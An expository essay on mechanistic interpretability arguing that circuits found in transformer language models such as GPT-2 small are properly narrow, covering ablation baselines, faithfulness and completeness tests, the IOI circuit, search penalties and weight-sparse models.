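# Should a circuit found for one task work on unrelated tasks? The case for narrow circuits

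## What a circuit is, and three ways it could extend to another task

A circuit is a sparse set of a neural network's parts, together with the connections between them, that accounts for the network's behaviour on one task. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained network's internals to work out how it computes its answers. Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Most published circuits explain small tasks, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence, or completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. A language model uses the same weights for these tasks and for everything else it does, so it is natural to ask whether a circuit found for one task should also work on unrelated tasks, and whether the model should still be able to do those tasks when the circuit is removed.

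### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary on how likely it is to come next. The raw scores, before the model converts them into probabilities, are called logits. The model keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and updates it layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own.

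Two kinds of component add to the streams. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it spreads weight over that position and the earlier ones (it "attends" to them), reads from the streams where the weight is large, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works within a single position. It reads the stream there, passes it through a few thousand small units called neurons, and adds the result back.

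Because components only add, the contribution of a head in layer 2 is still available to a block in layer 9 unless something in between cancels it. The input to any component is therefore a sum, with one term for each earlier component. This means the model can be treated as a graph whose nodes are the components. An edge from an earlier component to a later one represents the earlier component's term in the later one's input.

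Much circuit research uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the model. There are so many because each head has three separate inputs, each with its own edges (the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and the values, which determine what it copies). A circuit is a subgraph that runs from the input to the output, and it can contain very few of the model's edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for circuits, and its algorithm kept 68 edges for the task of completing a range of years.

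Researchers can also divide the model more finely, using single neurons as nodes instead of whole MLP blocks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used both divisions on five language models. The models had between 234 and 1,188 nodes at the coarse level and between 229,376 and 350,208 at the neuron level.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model, which GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". The rule is to output the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences,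 and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Their circuit contains 26 attention heads, and its main pathway has three steps. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream, which marks the name as a repeat. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this information and change the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend less to either "John". The name-mover heads attend to names earlier in the sentence and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. They now attend mostly to Mary, so they copy her name to the output.

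Some of the circuit's other heads offer a second way of noticing the repeat. Two "negative" name movers make the names they attend to less likely, which works against the right answer. Eight more heads are backups, which normally do not move the right name to the output but start to when the regular name movers are switched off. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout, so the circuit does not include them, although the model fails at the task if all the MLP blocks after the first are removed.

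### Switching parts off

The evidence for such an account comes from ablation, which means overwriting a part's activation (the values it outputs) so that it carries no information about the task. The experimenter has to choose what to replace the activation with, because later components still need a vector from that part.

Zero ablation replaces a part's activation with zeros. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant, which zeros remove. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a set of prompts. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. Resample ablation uses the part's activation on one other prompt. Hanna and colleagues create that prompt by changing the second "John" to a third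 name such as "Sally", so that it supports "John" and "Mary" about equally.

Mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the prompts and keep what is constant (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). A head ablated with the "Sally" sentence no longer carries the fact that John occurred twice, but it may still carry the fact that the sentence is English and that a name should come next. The replacement value and the prompts it comes from make up the baseline. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the altered prompt largely defines the task.

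An experimenter can apply any of these to a node, which changes what every later component receives from it, or to a single edge, which changes what one later component receives.

### Four tests of a circuit

Faithfulness asks how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model. The experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit, runs the task's prompts and measures what is left. Hanna and colleagues put the result on a common scale:

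faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b is the full model's performance on the ordinary prompts, b′ is its performance on the altered prompts, and m is the circuit's performance on the ordinary prompts. As an invented example, suppose the full model prefers "Mary" by 4.0 logits on the ordinary prompts and by 0.5 on the altered ones, while the circuit alone prefers "Mary" by 3.3. The score is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. An empty circuit, with every edge resampled from the altered prompt, would behave like the full model on that prompt and score 0. A circuit that matched the full model would score 1. Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline like b′. Their circuit fell short of the full model by 0.46 logits out of 3.56, which gives the often-quoted figure of 87% of the model's performance.

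A circuit can also score above 1. If it leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers, it can outperform the full model. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used "faithfulness" to mean both finding the parts that help performance and finding every part that affects it, whether it helps or hurts. They measure the two separately, so the extra performance counts in the circuit's favour on the first measure and as an error on the second.

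A necessity test instead ablates the circuit, leaves everything else running, and measures how far performance on the task falls. Deleting any large set of parts does some damage, so the fall means little without a comparison. Li and Subramani therefore also delete a random set of other parts, with as many heads and as many MLP blocks as the circuit. Their necessity score subtracts the accuracy after deleting the circuit from the accuracy after the random deletion, then divides the result by the intact model's accuracy. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set a harder standard for an ideal circuit. Once it is removed, the performance of the remaining model should be statistically independent of the intact model's performance.

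A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show why with a toy network in which a component C gives the right output if either A or B is working. Restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but deleting A alone changes nothing because B still works. If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone is not enough, but deleting A alone breaks the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found an example of the "either" case in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backups compensated.

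Completeness is meant to catch such hidden alternatives. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing the same group of parts from the circuit and from the full model reduces performance equally, whichever group is removed. A circuit that contains only one of two interchangeable routes fails this test, because removing that route ruins the circuit but barely affects the model. The IOI circuit looked complete when they removed groups at random, but a search for the worst case found groups whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart, 87% of the original logit difference. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers seldom run the test because it is complex and resource-intensive. *Language Model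 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "completeness" differently, to mean the share of performance that survives when the circuit is deleted. This measure, on which a perfect circuit scores 0, is much closer to necessity.

Finally, minimality requires that a circuit contain nothing superfluous. For every head in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. But published circuits often contain unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues examined four circuits from trained transformers, and for two of them, removing a fifth of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

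### Transfer, side effects and overlap

All four tests concern the task the circuit was found on. A second task raises three more questions, which people often conflate when they discuss whether circuits "generalise".

Circuit A transfers to task B if it can perform task B alone. To test this, the experimenter keeps circuit A, ablates the rest of the model and runs task B's prompts, which gives a cross-task faithfulness score. To test for side effects, the experimenter ablates circuit A, keeps the rest of the model and checks whether performance on task B drops. To measure overlap, the experimenter compares the two circuits' lists of parts without running the model again, usually by the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

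A small invented model with four parts and three tasks shows how far the answers can diverge. Part 1 puts the prompt into a form that parts 2 and 3 can use. Choosing a name, as in IOI, requires parts 1 and 2. Choosing a verb form ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are") requires parts 1 and 3. Recalling the colour of an object in the prompt can use either parts 1 and 2 together or part 4 alone. The smallest faithful circuits are therefore {1, 2} for names, {1, 3} for verbs and {4} for colours.

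| Question about the names circuit {1, 2} | Verbs, with circuit {1, 3} | Colours, with circuit {4} |
|---|---|---|
| Can it perform the task alone? | No | Yes |
| Does deleting it harm the task? | Yes | No |
| Overlap with the task's own circuit | 1/3 | 0 |

The names circuit cannot choose verbs, because it lacks part 3, but deleting it destroys the model's ability to choose verbs, because that removes part 1. By contrast, the names circuit can choose colours, and deleting it leaves the model still able to choose them. Someone who knew only that the names and colours circuits share no parts would guess that they are unrelated, which is right about deletion but wrong about transfer. The overlap also depends on the kind of circuit one looks for. A search for a complete circuit would list parts 1, 2 and 4 for colours, raising the overlap with names from 0 to 2/3 without any change in the model.

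Hanna and colleagues also point out that one task's circuit may work on a second task even if the second task's circuit doesn't work on the first. The Jaccard index can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions. For example, the names circuit can recall colours, but part 4 alone cannot choose names.

The example is artificial, but GPT-2 small has something like both of its unusual features. The backup name movers are a second route, and the first MLP block resembles part 1. Wang and colleagues found that this was the only MLP block that seriously hurt IOI performance when removed on its own, and Hanna and colleagues report that the edge into it from the input is often crucial on other tasks too.

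Side effects on other tasks are also called second-order effects, meaning knock-on consequences. In pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller, the same phrase refers to second derivatives. Near a minimum of the loss (the error that training reduces), the first derivatives are close to zero, so *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) gives the leading change in loss from altering the weights by δθ as about ½ δθ H δθ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes how Optimal Brain Damage, a classic pruning method, uses this estimate to find the weights that matter least. A weight's second-order effect in this sense can be large or small regardless of how removing the weight affects an unrelated task.

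Researchers disagree about how far a good circuit should extend beyond its task. On one side, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, report a major criticism of the field, that a circuit which explains one task may teach us nothing else about the model. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) links a model's success on newly worded sums to whether its circuit carries over. On the other side, Heimersheim and Nanda hold that patching experiments support claims only about the prompts they used, and Li and Subramani argue that a circuit found regardless of the task explains little about how the model solves a particular one.

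## Why circuits are built to cover one task

Much of this disagreement depends on how researchers extract circuits. A standard extraction starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and keeps the edges that carry the difference. Whatever the two prompts share stays constant throughout the test, so the test provides no basis for including edges that process only the shared content.

### How an altered prompt fixes the scope

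Hanna and colleagues write the procedure as a rule for what each node receives. Take a node v and all the edges that lead into it from earlier nodes u. Let z be the output of u in the current run, on the ordinary prompt, and let z′ be the output of u when the model reads the altered prompt. The marker i is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Then

input to v = Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ]

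where the sum runs over all the edges into v. If every i is 1, this is the intact model reading the ordinary prompt. If every i is 0, the model behaves as though it had read the altered one. In between, z is not quite what the intact model would produce, because u may itself have received a mixture of ordinary and altered inputs.

Rearranging the terms shows where the narrowness comes from:

input to v = Σ z′ + Σ i · (z − z′)

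The first sum does not depend on the circuit. An edge can affect the result only through the second sum, where it contributes nothing if z equals z′. A search that favours small circuits will therefore drop such an edge, even if the model relies heavily on what it carries.

In the IOI example, the altered prompt has "Sally" in place of the second "John". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the change can't affect activations at earlier positions, and those in the opening clause, "When Mary and John went to the store", are identical in the two runs. Information computed there, such as the fact that "Mary" and "John" are names, reaches later nodes even if the circuit leaves out the edges that carry it. The runs differ from the changed name onward, but they still share the grammar and the prediction that a name comes next, so the circuit has to supply little more than the information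 that "John" is repeated.

The measure of performance narrows the circuit further. Because the IOI score is the difference between the logits of two names, a component that raises both logits equally has no effect on it. A component that makes the model output a name rather than a verb or an article could therefore be essential to the answer and still be left out of the circuit.

Even small changes to the altered prompt can affect which heads a search keeps. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes previous-token heads, which copy "John" into the position of the next word, "went", where later heads use it to detect the repeat. Wang and colleagues found these heads by comparing each sentence with one in which all three names were different. If only the second "John" changes, the activations at "went" are the same in both runs, so a search that follows the rule above would not keep the heads for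 that work.

### From altered prompts to zeros

Other baselines delete more, and the circuit then has to supply more. The table applies five of them to IOI.

| Baseline | What it leaves in place | What the circuit has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with "Sally" | The first two names, the grammar, the expectation of a name | The repeat of "John", and the use the model makes of it |
| Average over IOI sentences | The grammar, the expectation of a name, the fact that some name repeats | Which names occur, and which one repeats |
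| Average over sentences with three different names | The grammar, the expectation of a name | The names and the repeat |
| Average over general text | Typical levels of activation | The grammar and the expectation of a name as well |
| Zero | Nothing | All of this, and any constant values that later parts rely on |

Wang and colleagues decided against averaging over IOI sentences because the average would have kept the information that a name was repeated. They also averaged separately over each sentence template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, and a joint average would have mixed their grammatical information.

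Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) chose the average over general text in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, where they looked for circuits in small models of Python code. One of their tasks is to predict whether a variable should be followed by ".add" or "+=", depending on whether an earlier line created it as a set or as a string. The two prompts in a pair use the same variable name, but the name differs between pairs. To answer, the model has to copy the name from one place to another, but an altered prompt from the same pair already contains the name, so the copying step drops out of the circuit. Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with altered prompts, but they found the resulting circuits unsatisfying on inspection.

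A broader baseline forces a circuit to include the general machinery that this task's prompts use, but that alone doesn't make the circuit work on other tasks, because it can still lack everything that only those tasks need. Deleting the circuit should, however, do more damage to the model's other abilities. A circuit that includes the machinery for expecting a name shares more with the rest of what the model does than one that only handles a repeated "John".

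### Scores that move with the baseline

Miller and colleagues measured how much the choice of ablation method affects published results. They list six choices, including the replacement value, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and whether to ablate every position in the text. They compared seven well-known studies, and each had used a different combination.

For the IOI circuit, the published figure of 87% came from replacing the activations of nodes outside the circuit with averages, only at the positions that the circuit left out. Ablating edges instead gave a median well above 100%, which is a problem because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and so did ablating at every position. Scores also varied greatly between prompts, with some in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity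 in two other published circuits, one for completing Python documentation and one for recalling which sport an athlete plays.

Miller and colleagues' clearest example comes from a toy model whose workings are fully known. It was built with Tracr, a program that compiles a short algorithm directly into the weights of a tiny transformer. At each position, the model reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries the position of each token, which the algorithm needs. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact and the circuit works without the edge. Setting the edge to zero destroys the information, so the circuit then needs the edge. Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic search methods, all based on resampling, against a "true" circuit that included such edges, and the methods appeared to miss part of it. When Miller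 and colleagues replaced this reference with the circuit that resampling requires, and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". Someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the decision to output a name should ablate with zeros, while someone who takes that decision as given should ablate with averages over similar sentences. On this view, a set of prompts has no best circuit until the experimenter also chooses the baseline and the measure.

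This explains the Tracr case completely, but probably not all of the variation in real models. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm. It can delete information the model needed, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For instance, an activation from another sentence may lead later components to treat "Peter" as the subject, although that name appears nowhere in the text. A low score due to spoofing is weak evidence of which task the circuit performs.

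To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson train a constant replacement value for each component, choosing the one that does the least damage on the task. For the median component on IOI, this value did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as averages. In circuits of 1,000 edges, the trained constants left 62% less error than averages and 88% less than resampling. None of these replacements carries any information about the particular prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the excess damage entirely to spoofing. But their method also narrows the circuit, because a constant trained on IOI sentences can supply anything that all IOI sentences share, and the circuit can then leave it out.

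More recent experiments suggest that the choice of baseline matters more than it had seemed, because it can change which of two circuits appears better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped some parts of published circuits for others to make many variants of equal size. They then checked whether the more faithful of two variants also did better on unseen prompts. On the task of completing a range of years, the more faithful variant did worse in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and in 53.4% under zeros. In those misranked pairs under zeros, it performed 26 percentage points worse on average. But zeros were more reliable than averages when Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with its variants, misranking only 3.9% of the pairs compared with 33.9%.

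Performance on the unseen prompts was itself measured with resampling, so a high rate for zeros partly reflects disagreement between the two baselines, not only errors caused by using zeros. But Geng and colleagues also found misrankings when both measurements used resampling. They attribute these to what they call context distortion, in which the retained parts receive inputs unlike those in the intact model. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, 96 of the misrankings reversed.

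Some findings hold up across different baselines. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible made it return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value matched to each prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backup heads in the IOI circuit. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75 depending on the baseline, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a ranking based on ablating heads together stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of altered input in models of protein sequences and found that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed. It seems that the baseline can considerably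 change which components are included in a circuit without changing the explanation of its core mechanism.

### Three arguments for narrow circuits

There are three reasons to keep circuits narrow, some stronger than others, even if the narrowness comes from the method and could be seen as a defect that a better method should fix.

A circuit explains a contrast between two prompts, and should be judged on that contrast. The search chose the IOI edges because they carry the difference between a repeated name and a new one. For a sentence about a war that began in 1741, the altered prompt changes the year to 1701, and the method gives no reason to expect the same edges to carry that difference. If the IOI circuit fails to complete the year, that isn't evidence against it as an explanation of how the model handles names.

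I find no way around this argument as a defence against failures on unrelated tasks, but it restricts what the circuit's discoverers can say.

The experiment shows how GPT-2 small uses a repeated name to choose between two candidates, given that it is about to output a name, but not how it handles indirect objects in general. The argument for narrow circuits can also excuse too much, because if researchers narrow the task description after every failure, no result can count against the circuit. They therefore need to state the prompts, the baseline and the measure before they run the test. The argument also does not excuse a circuit that fails on other prompts of its own task.

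Restricting a circuit to one task also helps keep it small. Miller and colleagues note that if only faithfulness and completeness matter, the entire network is trivially the best possible circuit, and only a requirement of simplicity rules it out. Each task added to a circuit can require edges that the earlier tasks did not need, and a subgraph that was faithful on every task would have to contain nearly everything the model uses. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1% to 2% of the model's edges. If such circuits shared no edges, roughly 50 to 100 tasks would use up all the edges in GPT-2 small, and a language model can do far more than 100 tasks.

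Real circuits do share edges, so the growth must be slower than this, though how much slower has to be measured. The argument is enough to reject the demand that a circuit work on every task, but a circuit for ten related tasks might still be barely larger than a circuit for one.

The remaining reason is that covering one task takes less computation. Gao and colleagues trained models in which most weights are zero, which makes circuits smaller and easier to read, but such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. They consider the computation needed to understand a leading model across everything it was trained on prohibitive, and propose to "save on compute by seeking to understand less". Researchers could train a sparse model to mirror a large one only on a narrow but important set of prompts, such as those that involve deception, refusal or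 the pursuit of goals. Gao and colleagues suggest that the result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

This is a proposal, and the evidence for it so far comes from much simpler behaviour. Gao and colleagues' tasks include closing a quotation mark and counting brackets. They expect complex behaviour in more capable models to produce extremely large and complicated circuits, even under optimistic assumptions. A narrow set of prompts can still involve complex behaviour. Deceptive prompts also have no obvious altered version to compare them with. Changing "John" to "Sally" removes little more than one fact, but an honest version of a deceptive exchange may differ in its topic, its tone and the goals it describes. Li and Janson warn that suitable pairs may be difficult or impossible to construct for more general behaviours. Using an average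 over general text avoids the need for pairs, but the circuit would then include much that is unrelated to deception.

A safety case also needs more than a narrow circuit supports, because the circuit accounts for behaviour on the prompts that researchers collected, while the worry about deception mostly concerns situations they did not think of. Finding a narrow circuit takes less work, which is a good reason to start with one for an important behaviour, but it provides no assurance about the prompts left out.

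### The catalogue objection

The most serious objection to narrow circuits is that, even if all of this is true, together they may not make the model easier to understand. Merullo and colleagues describe a pessimistic case in which a model handles every task in its own way, so a researcher could find a small, faithful circuit for each task and end up with a catalogue as complicated as the model. The argument from size strengthens this objection, because splitting a large object into many small ones does not reduce the total amount there is to understand.

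Merullo and colleagues' own reply is that models reuse parts. They found that about 78% of the most important heads were shared between IOI and a task about the colours of objects, so a catalogue could describe a common part once and refer back to it. However, the amount of reuse depends on the tasks. They also point out that the published circuit for completing a range of years shares essentially no specific heads with the IOI circuit. The objection is still partly right, because a researcher who studied each circuit in isolation, without comparing them, would never discover the shared parts that simplify the catalogue.

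A catalogue of circuits may also contain duplicates, because circuits with different edges may implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a single task, continuing a sequence of tokens that had appeared earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with equally common tokens also returned different circuits.

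As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and their tests detected the difference. So a catalogue that lists every distinct subgraph will overstate the number of mechanisms, perhaps by a lot. Correcting for this removes repeated entries for the same task, but it does not show that different tasks share a mechanism, which the pessimistic case denies.

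A last reply is that a catalogue of circuits can be useful without being simpler than the model. Someone who wants to know why a model refuses a certain kind of request needs only one entry. This answers the objection for people with a specific question, but not for those who hope to understand the whole model. For them, the value of narrow circuits depends on how much reuse there turns out to be.

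### Skills that ride along in the prompts

A circuit can also be broader than researchers intended. Prompts taken from real text require several abilities at once, and a search that tries to preserve the model's output will keep the parts for all of them. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of induction, the ability to continue an earlier pattern, such as predicting "B" after "A B … A". If some of the sample texts involve arithmetic, the circuit may contain parts for arithmetic too, and the usual accuracy measures will not reveal this.

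Chen and colleagues subtract the extra abilities. For each sample, they create two altered texts. A "background" text keeps the other abilities but doesn't call for the target skill, and a "self" text isolates what the model would predict from the last token alone, as when "Francis" leads to "Bacon". They extract a circuit from the original and from each altered text, then split each circuit into paths, which are chains of parts through successive layers. A path counts towards the skill if it appears in the original's circuit but in neither of the others, and they keep the paths that meet this condition in a large enough share of the samples.

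In GPT-2 small, this extra narrowing made related skills look more alike. Induction depends on a simpler skill, passing information from one token to the next. With one standard search method, only 19% of the edges in the induction circuit also appeared in the circuit for the simpler skill, but 74% did after the subtraction. The share of edges that the year-range task had in common with induction rose much less, from 5% to 13%. This bears on the catalogue objection because unrelated abilities in the prompts may have been hiding some of the reuse between circuits.

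The drawback is that skill paths cannot be tested for faithfulness in the usual way. They leave out the background and the last token's own contribution by design, so they cannot reproduce the model's output. Chen and colleagues accept this and test the paths by deleting them instead. After 500 random paths were removed, the model still gave its original answer in 18% to 30% of cases, compared with 8% or less after the paths for a skill were removed. But removing the paths for any one of the skills they tested had the same effect on the samples for all the others. This is expected if the skills are nested, with each more complex skill containing the simpler ones, but it would also happen if the paths were important to everything the model does. Testing an unrelated task after the deletion, such as completing a range of years, would distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment did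 not include such a test.

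## Circuit size against accuracy and breadth

Limiting a circuit to one task helps keep it small, but its size also depends on how much accuracy the researcher will give up. Many search methods express this trade-off in one formula, which also determines whether the circuit keeps parts that only some prompts need.

### A price for every part

These methods look for the set of parts that minimises

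task loss + λ × number of parts kept

The task loss measures how badly the circuit performs with everything else ablated. The researcher sets λ, the penalty for each part in the circuit. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, compare the circuit's output with the full model's, so a circuit that corrects one of the model's mistakes gets a worse score. Gao and colleagues instead compare the circuit's output with the right answer.

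In the best solution, removing any remaining part would raise the loss by at least λ. If λ is 0.01, for example, the search keeps a part that lowers the loss by 0.03 and removes one that lowers it by 0.004. If λ is raised to 0.05, the search removes both, and the circuit becomes smaller and less accurate. A part that only duplicates another doesn't lower the loss, so any λ above zero removes it. This is one reason such searches tend to miss backups and return incomplete circuits.

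A high λ also removes parts that matter a great deal on a few prompts. If a part lowers the loss by 0.5 on one prompt in a hundred, it lowers the average by only 0.005. A search with λ = 0.01 drops it, even though the model may fail on those prompts without it. The same thing happens when a researcher looks for one circuit for ten tasks and averages their losses. A part that serves all ten tasks stays if it lowers each loss by 0.01, but a part that serves only one has to lower that task's loss by 0.1. Unless the researcher reduces λ as the number of tasks grows, the search will keep the parts the tasks share and discard those that only one task needs.

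Nobody can try every possible circuit, since even the 156 components of GPT-2 small have about 10^47 subsets. Mondorf and colleagues instead give each part a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its real activation is mixed with the replacement value. They adjust all these numbers together by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, and gradually push each one to 0 or 1. Gao and colleagues keep each part fully on or off at every step of the search. Afterward, they adjust the number of parts until the circuit just reaches a chosen loss, to compare the sizes of equally accurate circuits.

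### Scoring a method at many sizes

Comparing methods at only one circuit size can mislead, because one method may find better small circuits and another better large ones. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to 100%, and plot the results as a curve. The area under this curve is their integrated circuit performance ratio, which is high when the circuits strongly favour the right answer. The area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1 is their integrated circuit-model distance, which is 0 if circuits of every size behave like the full model.

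Suppose circuits made of randomly chosen edges have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 50% of the edges, and reach 1 only when the whole model is included. The first half of the range adds 0.5 to the distance. The second half, where the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, adds 0.25. Random circuits scored this total, 0.75, on IOI in GPT-2 small, while the best methods scored 0.02 or 0.03.

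Mueller and colleagues compare the sizes of circuits with different kinds of parts by converting everything into edges. A whole node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and half the dimensions of its output count as half of those edges, so including a whole node can add many edges to a circuit's measured size. On the same IOI task, a search that scored whole nodes had a distance of 0.24, compared with 0.03 for the corresponding search over single edges.

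However, the scores are a poor measure of very small circuits, because every percentage point of size carries the same weight. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0 up to 2% of the edges and 1 from 5% upwards would still score about 0.035, close to the best results. Yet it would have failed completely at the 1% to 2% of edges that Hanna and colleagues aim for. The curve itself is more informative for anyone who wants a small circuit.

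The benchmark has since become an open competition, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Combining the scores of four search methods raised the best performance ratio for IOI in GPT-2 small from 2.30 to 2.43. Ratios above 1 are possible because a circuit can outperform the full model. Entrants submitted a separate circuit for each task, so the competition did not test how covering two tasks with one circuit affects its size or accuracy.

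### Models trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues changed the model instead of the search for circuits. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

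A node in their circuits can be a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head (one number in its query, key or value vector), or a single entry of the residual stream that a layer reads or writes. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes, so edge counts in these models are not comparable with counts of edges between whole heads and MLP blocks.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In some, the model had to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, decide from a file's name whether to read or write it, or tell a "for" loop from a "while" loop. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

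Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss, which was about as good at predicting code in general. The ratio was about the same at other target losses. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact severely damaged performance on its task. Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but a worse model, while adding parameters and keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and a better model.

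The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark, single or double. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token in the string attends back to the opening mark. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the last token, where the model outputs the matching closing mark.

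The two neurons and the head's two channels (one for the key and query, one for the value) have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The string-closing circuit uses 9 of them, so the other 32, or 78%, presumably serve something else. Deleting those four parts would cut all 41 edges. Gao and colleagues also found that some of the circuit's nodes respond to more than one concept in ordinary code. So a circuit can be tiny and easy to describe even though its parts also belong to other circuits.

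Counting brackets is harder. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One attention head roughly estimates depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a second head turns that estimate into a yes-or-no decision. A simplified drawing of the mechanism has only 7 nodes and 4 edges. But its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, about 47 each, compared with about 10 for each of the four parts in the string circuit. The drawing also leaves out 59 smaller parts with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out the string circuit from its connections without any prompts for that task, but doubt this is possible for brackets.

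These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers and lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement but do not think such models will ever be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it difficult to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

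*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing model, GPT-2 small. It replaces each attention and MLP weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices, treats the connections between the two as units of a circuit, and then adjusts the remaining weights. This took 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.88 billion for a model trained to be sparse from the start, and the two models had almost the same loss (3.44 and 3.45). On two tasks, their circuits were about equally small. On two others, including IOI, deleting the circuit hardly affected performance in the model trained to be sparse, but impaired it in the converted model, as expected.

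This method does reduce training, but it doesn't achieve Gao and colleagues' result with a hundredth of the compute. The token count leaves out the original training of GPT-2, and only about 68% of the weights in this comparison were zero, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained. Yan and colleagues also found the familiar trade-off in a single matrix, where sparser factors gave smaller circuits but reproduced the model slightly less well.

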